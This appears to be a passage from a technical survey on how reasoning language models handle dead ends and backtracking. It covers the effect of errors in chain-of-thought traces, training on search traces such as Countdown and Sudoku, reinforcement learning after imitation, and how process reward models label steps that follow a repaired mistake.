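Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, did the reverse and added failures to good reasoning. They gave the open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2 roughly the first 15% of a correct puzzle solution, inserted a failure and let the model finish. Each condition used 300 Bridges puzzles, which involve connecting numbered islands, and 300 Undead puzzles, which involve placing monsters so that lines of sight through mirrors match the clues.

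| What the model continues from | Bridges | Undead |
|---|---|---|
| Correct start | 66.2% | 44.7% |
| Correct start plus repeated correct moves, as filler | 67.3% | 44.3% |
| Correct start plus two wrong paths, each followed by a return | 62.2% | 39.0% |
| Correct start plus one move that breaks a rule | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| A wrong path in place of the correct start, with no return | 45.4% | 33.3% |

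Errors that stayed in place clearly hurt performance. The last row somewhat overstates the harm of a wrong path, since the model also lost its correct start. Wrong paths followed by a return lowered scores by 4.0 and 5.7 points, but neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that such repetition is a symptom of searching and does not cause failure.

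The samples are too small to rule out that the inserted paths lower accuracy. The margin of error on each difference is about 8 points either way, so the loss could be as large as the smaller ones in the deletion experiment. On the hardest puzzles, accuracy fell from 32% to 24% on Bridges and from 9% to 2% on Undead, with only 100 puzzles in each group. The inserted paths were also moves generated from a puzzle solver's output, and a long dead end in the model's own words might influence it more.

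The experiment shows that how often a flaw appears can be a misleading guide to its effect. A second model labelled DeepSeek V3.2's own traces and found repeated reasoning in 33% of the failed ones and rule-breaking moves in only 4%. Rule-breaking moves were about as common in correct traces, yet inserting a single one lowered the score by about 11 points.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found that nine open-weight models recovered from most disruptions to their reasoning. The researchers inserted wrong steps, invented facts or irrelevant text at five points in each model's own trace and sampled eight continuations. For most models and disruptions, the majority of continuations were still correct on nearly every problem. Early disruptions did more harm, and recovery could more than triple the length of the trace.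 But the experiment used only problems that all nine models had already solved, which biases the results towards recovery, just as sampling failed traces biases results towards harm.

The opening of a trace may matter most. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) stopped models at the first "Alternatively" and made them answer from what they had written so far. When that early answer was wrong, the full trace was 40% less accurate on average. This is a correlation, and problems that are hard for the model may cause both the wrong early answer and the lower final accuracy.

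They also tested this directly by taking a correct written solution, removing the sentences that announced the answer, and placing the rest at the start of a trace. Changing the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working reduced final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. However, the unaltered text nearly gives the answer away, so some of this fall comes from losing that help.

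A fairer comparison is with a model that sees only the question. Liao and colleagues built a test of 53 questions, each with a wrong opening written by one of the smaller models. Most of the eight models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower with the wrong opening than without it, a loss of about two to six questions. The largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost nothing. An ordinary wrong start probably does less damage, because Liao and colleagues kept only openings from which two smaller models failed to recover.

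### Checking an answer already found

Some abandoned attempts come after the model has reached an answer it could submit. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined these in *First Try Matters*, using eight models and five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to mark each candidate answer in a trace, and counted everything after the first one as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

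Those percentages make reflection look less useful than it is, because most first answers are already right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and token use fell by 30%. Stopping early left 19.1% of answers wrong, and letting the model continue would have cut that share by a fifth.

The measure also leaves out dead ends that come before the first candidate answer. In the 24 puzzle, an attempt that comes to 22 isn't a candidate, so abandoning it doesn't count as reflection. The finding is therefore about checking answers and provides little evidence about search.

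Checking may also fail because models do it badly. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that most checks after an answer were shallow. Prompting for deeper reflection fixed 43 of 62 cases in which the model had failed to correct itself, though any second attempt would probably have fixed some of the 43.

Kang and colleagues then tested whether reflection in training data is useful. They cut off correct traces after one to six candidate answers and trained two models to imitate them, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on traces with six candidates gave 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for only 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that reflection often works through a problem in several ways, so the model learns more methods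 from each problem, but they did not test this explanation directly.

Training on traces with real corrections had no special benefit. Varying the share of these traces in the training data from 0 to 100% changed accuracy by at most 1.7 points, with no consistent direction, and the models got no better at correcting themselves. Reinforcement learning also did little for self-correction. It improved first answers by 4.6 points in one model and 7.7 in another, but the contribution of reflection rose by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

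If reinforcement learning rewarded reflection only when it changed the answer, nearly all of this text would earn no reward, even though training a model to imitate it improves the model's first try.

### The cost of abandoning a good line

A dead end can also be a line of reasoning that would have worked. Li and colleagues compared the effects of different failures in their analysis of Qwen3-8B's traces. The second column of the table gives the median share of the trace that an event takes up afterwards. For an abandoned branch, this is everything the model writes before it returns. The odds ratio again compares traces of the same length on the same task.

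| Failure | Share of the trace affected | Odds ratio of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a branch that could still succeed | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Dropping a subgoal that is still achievable | 46.7% | 1.24 |
| Deriving a result that earlier results don't permit | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Recording a false result for a check | 0.4% | 1.70 |
| Deriving a result again after other work | 0.3% | 0.98 |

These figures suggest that abandoning attempts mostly uses up tokens, while false statements mostly reduce accuracy. That agrees with the puzzle experiment, where errors left in place did the most damage. However, the odds ratio compares traces of equal length, so it would miss the harm if leaving a good branch makes a trace longer and longer traces fail more often. Traces that ran out of tokens did use more of them on steps that could no longer lead to a solution.

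Wang and colleagues found a much stronger association. In the models they studied, wrong responses were 225% longer than correct ones and changed approach 418% more often. But these figures come from comparing responses across different problems, and the models also changed approach more often as problems got harder.

Their penalty on words that announce a switch is an intervention, though it involves no training. It subtracts 3 from the score of each such word during the first 600 tokens of a line of reasoning, which divides the odds of choosing it by about 20. Accuracy rose in every case they tested:

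| Model and test | Switch words per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, science questions | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH problems | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |

The biggest accuracy gain in the table came where the number of switch words fell least, although that was also where accuracy had the most room to rise. If switching itself were the problem, the largest reductions should bring the largest gains, but the table shows nearly the reverse. The timing of a switch may matter more than the total number of switches, since the penalty applies only early in each line of reasoning. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so a few of them could account for much of the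 gain.

### Reversals in a model that writes no trace

Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, found a correlation in the opposite direction. Their 3.5-billion-parameter model passes its internal state through the same layers 30 times instead of writing out its reasoning. After each pass, they read off which of four answers the model favoured. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three passes and then settled on another. Accuracy in these cases was 34% higher than in the rest.

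The 34% is almost certainly a relative difference. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of its reversals, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the other cases at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put them at about 39%.

This model differs from one that writes out its reasoning in ways that could explain the result. It always makes 30 passes, so a reversal uses no extra computation, and a successful run can't look better just because it stopped searching early. Each pass replaces the internal state, whereas a rejected line in a written trace stays there for the model to reread. Still, Cui and Ye did not block reversals to see whether accuracy fell. The model may reverse itself mainly on questions it can answer correctly but where it first favors a similar wrong option. In 72% of reversals, the answer it abandoned was the wrong option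 closest in meaning to the question.

### From lower accuracy to a penalty

Suppose dead ends really do reduce the accuracy of what follows. It still doesn't follow that training should penalise them.

Harder problems produce more dead ends. Wang and colleagues report this for changes of approach, and *SmartSwitch* reports it for premature changes. A penalty on dead ends therefore falls most heavily on the problems that need the most search. GRPO removes some of this effect because it compares rollouts on the same problem. But with an outcome reward alone, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails, and adding a penalty changes that. If each dead end is penalized by 0.01 and four failed rollouts contain 0, 2, 4 and 6 dead ends, their rewards are 0, −0.02, −0.04 and −0.06. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the rollout with no dead ends has an advantage of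 +1.34 and the one with six has −1.34. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages. The model would therefore learn to give up sooner on problems it can't yet solve.

Deleting a branch afterwards also differs from never exploring it. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the model continued from the point before the branch with no limit on tokens, so it could still try other dead ends or repeat the same one. The gain shows that the model did better without one particular failure in its context, not that a model that explores less would do better. In the earlier example with three approaches, a model that gives up after the first has no dead ends to reread, but its accuracy falls from 70% to 33%.

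A penalty could improve accuracy if the model learned to recognise poor approaches before trying them. Liao and colleagues offer some evidence that this is possible. They generated the first 512 tokens of 64 traces, scored these openings with a process reward model and continued only the best 16. Majority voting over these 16 was about as accurate as voting over all 64 and used less than 30% of the tokens. However, majority votes often change little between 16 and 64 samples, which weakens this evidence.

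If rereading failed work causes the harm, a more direct remedy is to remove that work from the context and let the model keep searching. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) does this by replacing a failed branch with a short note.

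## Training on search traces that include mistakes

A model has to learn how to backtrack from a dead end, but most of the text it learns from contains only finished solutions. A textbook proof, for example, leaves out the approaches its author tried and dropped. Researchers have therefore written out whole searches, dead ends included, and trained models to imitate them. This training uses no reward and raises the probability of every token in the text, including those in the dead ends.

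### Turning a search into text

*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee et al., 2024) set the pattern for much of this work. Its task was Countdown, a general version of the 24 puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. The possible moves form a tree with the four numbers at its root. Each branch replaces two numbers with the result of an arithmetic operation on them. There are 24 ways to do this with four numbers, 12 with three and 4 with two, so the tree has 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 complete paths. A path solves the puzzle if the single number left at the end equals the target.

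A program searches this tree and writes a line for each step. The lines give the current numbers and the target, the operation tried, the resulting state, the next state visited, and whether a final result equals the target. Backtracking appears as a move to an earlier state. The text leaves out the scores the program uses to decide which branches look promising, so the model has to learn to judge branches itself.

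In one example, the target is 18 and the numbers are 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. The search trace for the same puzzle generates 30 intermediate states before it reaches a different solution: 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18. The program has 30 and 12 by the sixth state, but it generates 24 more states before it subtracts 12 from 30 because it works through the tree level by level. A model that imitates this trace learns to delay the final step in the same way.

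Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 traces with 12 search procedures that differed in how they moved through the tree and scored branches. Only 57% of the traces reach the target, but the researchers kept the failures in the training data. They trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these traces and a second model on direct solutions to all 500,000 problems. The model trained on search traces solved 51.3% of new problems, while the model trained on direct solutions solved 25.7%.

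The search model did better although its training data contained far fewer solutions. But the comparison favours the search model because it can make dozens of attempts in one response, while the other model gets only one. The search model's response counts as correct if a solution appears anywhere in it.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further on its own output. One method fine-tuned the model on newly generated traces that reached the target, and three rounds of this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The other used a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces, and it raised accuracy by about 6 points. Both methods made the model's arithmetic more reliable and its searches shorter. The improved models solved about 36% of a set of training problems that the search program had failed on when it made the data, though some of those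 would have been easy for one of the other 11 procedures. The models also solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 procedures could solve, which shows that they weren't limited to copying.

### The credit that imitation gives

Imitation makes the same update as REINFORCE with R − b fixed at 1. Every token gets the same positive credit, including those in dead ends and in the 43% of traces that never reach the target. GRPO, by contrast, gives negative credit to a rollout that fails.

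The model makes mistakes about as often as they appear in the traces. If the search program starts with a fruitless operation in 70% of the traces from some position, the loss is lowest when the model gives that operation a probability of 70%. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that a model trained this way learns to make the mistake as well as to fix it.

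The search program calculates correctly, so the mistakes in its traces are true equations that don't reach the target, such as 8 + 8 + 3 + 3 = 22, rather than false ones such as 8 × 3 = 25. A model trained on these traces is therefore more at risk of searching inefficiently than of learning false arithmetic.

Training only on direct solutions avoids this problem, but then the model never sees a dead end. Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, prove in a toy example that this can leave a model unable to backtrack reliably. A very simple model, whose next move depends only on its last one, walks through a graph. W branches lead from a fork to different goals, and each branch has K places where L parallel edges join the same two points. Fine-tuning on shortest paths teaches the model to walk outwards. The shortest paths never include a walk back from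 the wrong goal, so the model still picks edges at random there, as it did before training. When L is 5, it continues towards the fork from each of these places only one time in six, and otherwise heads back out.

The time to reach the right goal then grows in proportion to W × Lᴷ. With L = 5 and K = 10, Lᴷ is about 9.8 million. After reinforcement learning with an outcome reward and a length penalty, the time grows only in proportion to W × K. Wei and Kim also prove that a fresh model can learn to backtrack efficiently by imitating the trained model's traces, so imitating a search can work well if the search is good.

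### One long search or many short attempts

Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison between search traces and direct solutions, but gave both kinds of model the same amount of computation for answering. For Countdown and for Sudoku, they trained one model on the traces of a depth-first search, which follows a branch to its end before trying another, and a second model on the same traces cut down to the correct path. The search program solved 57% of the Countdown problems, and the direct model trained only on those.

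At test time, the search model generated one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The direct model sampled many separate solutions, and a checker counted the problem as solved if any of them was correct. Each new token attends to all earlier ones, so attention computation grows with the square of the trace's length. A single trace of 4,096 tokens needs about eight times as much attention computation as eight solutions of 512 tokens.

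The direct model solved more Countdown problems than the search model at every level of computation. But on hard Sudoku boards, with about 20 of the 81 cells filled in, the search model solved more, though its lead shrank as the computation allowance grew.

Qin and colleagues give two reasons for the Countdown result. The first is that the traces tie the model to the program's way of searching. Where the program had made many mistakes before finding a solution, the search model tended to make many too, whereas the direct model solved most of its problems within ten attempts. Enlarging the search model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help, presumably because the program's own success rate of 57% limited it. Training on traces from a mixture of 32 search procedures raised accuracy, but the model still didn't overtake the direct one.

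The second reason is that the traces make the model write out work it could do internally. Qin and colleagues shortened the traces by leaving out one step of lookahead, so the model had to compute the result of the last operation internally. The model trained on the shorter traces solved 124 of the 200 test problems, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model. Evidently, even a model with 17 million parameters doesn't need every dead end in a search trace.

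Sudoku probably came out differently because its search tree is deeper. A separate attempt succeeds only if every choice is correct. If each choice is right 80% of the time, an attempt with three choices succeeds 51% of the time and one with twenty succeeds about 1% of the time. Countdown with four numbers takes three operations, while a hard Sudoku has more than 50 empty cells. Qin and colleagues tested this explanation by joining two Countdown problems into one, which narrowed the direct model's lead and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells narrowed the search model's lead for the 38-million-parameter models, but the smaller models showed no clear pattern.

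The direct model's success on Countdown also depends on a checker to pick out a correct answer from its attempts. When Qin and colleagues instead took the direct model's most common answer, accuracy was close to that of a single attempt. Countdown may be an unusually bad case for voting, because its problems often have several correct solutions, which split the vote. Still, a model without a checker can't use the direct model's successful strategy.

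### Training the return without the mistake

A model can train on search traces that include mistakes without learning to reproduce them if the loss skips the tokens in each failed step. The failed step stays in the training text but gets zero credit, while the backtracking that follows gets positive credit.

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train a model to output, after a wrong step, a special token that signals a return. Each backtracking example consists of the beginning of a correct Countdown solution, one wrong step and the token. The loss includes the correct beginning and the token but not the wrong step. Some wrong steps are operations that lead nowhere, as in a search trace. Others contain false arithmetic or use a number that isn't available, which a search program would never do. Half of the training examples are ordinary solutions without backtracking.

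To answer a question, the model samples N continuations. The procedure sets aside those that contain the return token, and it can back some of them up one step and resample. It then picks the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. The table shows accuracy on problems whose targets appeared in training but whose sets of numbers are new.

| Training and answering method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
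|---|---|---|
| Solutions only, most likely token at each step | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Backtracking data, most likely token at each step | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, no returns | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, one round of returns | 73.5% | 64.1% |

The backtracking data alone did not improve the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Nearly all the gain came from sampling many continuations and discarding those that the model had marked as wrong. Going back added only 3 to 4 points, so the token was useful mainly as a judgement on the step before it. Yang and colleagues didn't report what the solutions-only model would achieve with 32 samples and the same selection rule. The 1B model reached 41.3% when a separate reward model chose among 8 samples, but fell to 25.6% with 32 samples, apparently because the reward model gave high scores to some wrong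 answers.

They then fine-tuned the 1B model on the correct solutions this procedure found. Its accuracy without sampling rose by about 40 points after one round, and after three rounds it was higher than with the search. By then the model could usually write the solution directly. On this puzzle, the search seems to have been most useful for finding better solutions to train on.

### Where to return to

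How far a model should backtrack depends on where it went wrong. Suppose it is trying to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8. It multiplies 8 by 3 to get 24, adds 3 to get 27 and subtracts 8 to get 19. Undoing the subtraction and the addition isn't enough, because 24, 3 and 8 can't make 24. The model has to undo the multiplication too. In another attempt, it might compute 3 − 8 ÷ 3 = ⅓ and then multiply 8 by ⅓. It should undo only that last step, because dividing 8 by ⅓ gives 24 and starting again would discard the hard part of the solution.

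Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua made this choice central to their theory of the Diligent Learner. *Search, Fail, Recover* describes the theory as having two main conditions. The model must propose a correct next step with at least some fixed probability, and after a wrong branch it must return to the latest point from which a solution is still possible. If both hold, a depth-first search avoids the exponential growth in effort that simpler methods require. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Starting again after every mistake would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. Returning to the last good step would take an average of two tries per step, or 20 in all, if the model notices each mistake immediately. *Visual Attention Reasoning via Hierarchical Search and Self-Verification* (2025) sets a similar condition for questions about images.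 A model that has left the correct path must return to a valid earlier step with probability at least 1 − ε.

*Search, Fail, Recover* turns the theory into a training method called Pyligent, which works as follows:

1. The model first learns from correct solutions, written as numbered steps. This teaches it the format and gives it some chance of proposing good steps.
2. The model then continues from various points in those solutions. A validator, which is a program that knows the rules of the task, checks each step it proposes.
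3. Another program stores the successful and failed branches in a tree. Suppose the model follows correct step A with B, C and D, and D breaks a rule. The branch left the correct path after A, so A becomes the backtrack target.
4. The tree supplies new training examples. In one, the model reads A, B, C and D and learns to output a return to A, with a reason. In another, it reads A and a summary of the failed branch, and learns to continue with the correct step E.
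5. The cycle repeats. It begins near the end of the solutions, where little remains to do, and moves towards the start.

In the examples that teach the model to backtrack, the failed steps appear only as input. The summary states why the branch failed, its first step, and the step that broke the rule. When the trained model backtracks, a summary like this replaces the failed branch in its context.

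The table compares Pyligent with training on correct solutions alone. The hidden-graph model has 0.6 billion parameters and the others have 4 billion.

| Task | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a path through a hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| 4×4 Sudoku with written explanations, mixed | 31% | 58% |
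| 4×4 Sudoku with written explanations, hardest | 20% | 34% |
| Blocksworld, rearranging stacks of blocks | 29.4% | 50.4% |

The hidden graph gives the largest gain because it makes backtracking unavoidable. The model is given only the exits from its current position, with no information about which lead to dead ends. The result shows that 300 training problems are enough to teach a small model to backtrack. It provides little evidence about whether backtracking helps on tasks where a better model could have chosen correctly at the start.

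In Blocksworld the model could have backtracked, but backtracking explains only a small part of the gain. Pyligent was the only method to solve about 25% of the tasks, and only about 11% of those successes involved a backtrack. In the rest, the model chose better moves, probably because exploration had given it more varied training examples. Kang and colleagues similarly found that training models on traces with extra reflection mostly improved their first answers.

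In one variation on the Sudoku experiment, the model made three passes over the failed branches instead of one. It chose better backtrack targets but usually solved fewer puzzles. In another, a fresh model fine-tuned once on all the data from the exploration reached 69% to 74% on the mixed puzzles, so the repeated rounds accounted for much of the gain.

The summaries improved results on the mixed puzzles, but in Feng and colleagues' deletion experiment, a summary of the failed branch worked no better than removing the branch. The difference may be because Pyligent trains the model to use its summaries, and each summary includes the move that failed.

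### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Imitation fixes the credit for each step in advance, but reinforcement learning can change it later. Qin and colleagues continued training both of their Countdown models with GRPO, on the same problems as before. They rewarded only the outcome, so the models were free to drop the habits they had learned by imitation. The search model improved at every level of computation. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of the test problems, compared with 57% for the program it had imitated, and its mistakes no longer matched the program's.

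GRPO affected the direct model differently. The model now solved just over 40% of the problems on its first attempt, but it could already solve all of these within 64 samples before GRPO. Its samples also became so similar that further attempts added little. The search model kept improving with more computation, but it only reached about the accuracy that the direct model had achieved with repeated sampling before GRPO.

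Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the behaviour sometimes appears in successful rollouts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) used this to explain why Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy on Countdown while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of the same size given the same training, reached about 30%. Before training, Qwen already backtracked and checked its results much more often than Llama did, and it also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often.

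They then briefly trained Llama to imitate traces that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display these behaviours. During the reinforcement learning that followed, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Traces filled with placeholder text left it at 30% to 35%, even when they were just as long, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. When the traces showed all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking and weakened the other two. Further pretraining on mathematical web text selected for such behaviours also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

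One result bears directly on the problem of imitating mistakes. Llama did just as well when every example trace ended in a wrong answer.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the number of mistakes in the examples. They took correct solutions to puzzles (Countdown, full-size Sudoku and Arc 1D) and inserted wrong branches, each followed by backtracking. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate these solutions before reinforcement learning. In Arc 1D, the model has to work out from examples how one row of numbers turns into another.

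| Puzzle | Accuracy before training | After examples with no backtracks | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy with that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 5 | 28.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks in the examples. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding about deep search trees, but it is based on three puzzles, and at the start the model could solve almost no instances of any of them. The Sudoku results are also uneven, since training broke down with one backtrack and with ten, but examples with none gave a usable model. With no examples at all, the reward stayed at 0.1, which the model earned just for formatting its answer correctly. The difference between zero and one backtrack on Countdown is large enough to take seriously, but the figure of five backtracks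 for Sudoku may not hold up in other runs.

They also compared training on correct and incorrect traces. For Countdown, they collected long traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on each group performed similarly. The same was true on seven of the eight tasks they tried when the model was trained on its own short traces.

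A likely reason is that most of a wrong trace is still a reasonable search. Rollout C in the 24 puzzle, for example, tests a sum and rejects it before submitting a wrong answer. A model that imitates it learns both the checking and the wrong answer, but the outcome reward penalises the wrong answer during reinforcement learning. The imitation stage therefore only needs to supply behaviour that reinforcement learning can select from.

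The steps in an example do have to fit the problem. When Cai and colleagues paired each problem with a trace written for a different problem, accuracy after reinforcement learning was 0% on all three puzzles. The model had learned to write traces unrelated to the question, and reinforcement learning didn't undo this.

Visible backtracking isn't necessary for every task. Cai and colleagues found that training on short correct traces, which rarely contained backtracking, improved later reinforcement learning on six of eight tasks. The exceptions were Countdown and Sudoku, the two tasks that most clearly call for search. Most of the evidence for teaching backtracking comes from these two games.

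### From puzzles to competition mathematics

All these experiments use puzzles or planning tasks whose solutions a program can check exactly, and the models they train have at most 4 billion parameters. In a puzzle, the program can also identify which step broke a rule or which branch is a dead end, whereas a mathematics problem usually comes with only a final answer.

In *Reflective Recovery*, Chen, Pi and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to this setting and tested it on models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A model attempts each of 3,000 difficult mathematics problems eight times. The method cuts each failed attempt in half, has the model continue five times from the cut, and keeps the continuations that reach the right answer. Training uses the first half of the failed attempt as context and computes the loss only on the successful continuation.

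They compared this with the usual method of fine-tuning on complete correct attempts, using 6,000 traces for each.

| Model and test | Before training | Complete correct attempts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 53.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 34.7% | 37.5% |
| 7B, Minerva mathematics | 37.6% | 46.7% | 47.8% |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 66.6% | 69.4% | 69.7% |
| 14B, AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 43.3% | 45.3% |
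| 14B, Minerva mathematics | 43.8% | 47.4% | 50.7% |

Training on attempts that recovered from mistakes beat training on ordinary correct attempts on all seven tests for both models, but the average lead was only about 1.4 points. Training on ordinary correct attempts also produced most of the 7B model's 10-point gain on Minerva.

Chen and colleagues argue that recoveries matter more as the data grows. When they increased the data from 8,000 to 10,000 traces, the 7B model trained on correct attempts fell from 35.3% to 30.0% on AIME 2025. The model trained on recoveries rose from 37.7% to 43.3%, but only with a second round of data from problems where the first round of continuations had failed. Without that data, its score also fell, from 40.0% to 33.3%. The second round may have helped simply by adding harder problems. Mixing 4,000 correct attempts with 6,000 recoveries gave slightly better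 results than recoveries alone on most tests.

It also isn't clear that the model learned to recover from errors. The first half of a failed attempt may contain no error, and keeping only the cases where a continuation succeeded makes an error-free first half more likely. Every recovery comes from a problem that the model had failed at least once, whereas the complete correct attempts can come from easier problems. Cutting the attempts at three quarters of their length should leave more errors in the part the model reads. The later cut raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 60.0%, but it left Minerva unchanged and lowered the other five scores. The trained model wrote phrases such as "I was wrong" more often, 88 times against 60 on AIME 2024, but this doesn't show that the corrections were right. To test whether practice at recovery causes the gain, Chen and colleagues would have to find the first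 error in each failed attempt and compare cuts made just before it with cuts made just after.

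## Judging steps that come after an error

Researchers train process reward models on steps labelled right or wrong to find where an attempt goes wrong. The usual labelling methods date from when models wrote short solutions and rarely went back to fix earlier steps, so one mistake normally spoiled everything after it. In a long trace, the model may correct the mistake and then write the whole solution.

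### Stopping at the first error

The best-known human labels are in PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 step labels that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked each step of a model's solution to a mathematics problem as positive, neutral or negative. In the main phase they stopped at the first negative step, which kept the work affordable and made it simpler to compare step labels with labels for the final answer alone. As a result, the steps after the first error have no labels.

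Other projects label the steps after the first error without examining them. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first significant error, and every step after it counts as incorrect. A significant error is either faulty reasoning or a step that makes the solution unreachable unless the model revises that step.

*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally states the underlying assumption that an answer is correct if and only if every step is correct. A trace that writes 8 × 3 = 25, drops it and then solves the 24 puzzle violates this assumption, because the false product would have to count as correct.

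First-error labels are still common in 2026. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert an error into a verified chain of reasoning and recompute every later step from it, so their faulty examples never recover. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no human labels but still aims to find the first wrong step. The standard test, ProcessBench, also requires models to identify only the first error, so recognising a later repair doesn't improve a model's score.

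### Judging a step by its continuations

Math-Shepherd, published in 2024, replaced human labellers with sampling, a method called Monte Carlo labelling. A model continues the solution several times from the end of a step, and a program checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

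Hard labels can be wrong in both directions when a model backtracks. Suppose a model solves the 24 puzzle 25% of the time, and writing 8 × 3 = 25 doesn't lower that rate because the model soon drops the line. At least one of eight continuations then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or 90%, so the false step is usually labeled correct. On a harder problem, a correct step might lead to a solution only 5% of the time. All eight continuations then fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the correct step is usually labeled incorrect.

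In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) try to remove both kinds of error. A language model checks whether each successful continuation reached the answer by explicitly revising or negating the step in question. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both writing and judging the continuations, agreement with PRM800K's human labels rose from an F1 score of 0.521 to 0.685 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The correction helped more than using a larger model, since uncorrected labels from a 32-billion-parameter model reached only 0.549.

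Failed continuations are harder to correct, because they contain no sign that the earlier step was sound. Xie and colleagues therefore train a process reward model in rounds and replace the labels that differ sharply from its predictions. The model's average score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the corrected ones, and to 57.4 after the extra rounds. But both tests concentrate on the first error, so they barely measure how well the method labels the steps after a repair.

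Xie and colleagues argue that a step's correctness shouldn't depend on which model continues from it. That holds for a label that records whether the step is true. But a soft label also estimates the step's value, which does depend on the model. A false step has a high value if the model can easily repair it, so a high value shouldn't be taken as evidence that the step is true.

### Labels that can turn right again

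In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) measured how existing process reward models handle repaired mistakes. They collected two sets of solutions with correct final answers, one without mistakes and one with mistakes that the model had later corrected. The table shows how often each reward model accepted the solutions as correct.

| Process reward model | No mistakes | Repaired mistakes |
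|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Solutions with repairs are probably longer and come from harder problems, which may account for some of the drop. But a fall from 0.79 to 0.27 is large, and a system that used that model to choose answers would reject most solutions that recovered from an error.

Their remedy is to use two labelling rules. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier mistake is also wrong. Under error cessation, a step is right if it corrects the mistake or starts a new, error-free approach. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 is given the reference answer and applies the rules to each step. Human annotators accepted 96.3% of its labels and explanations, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o.

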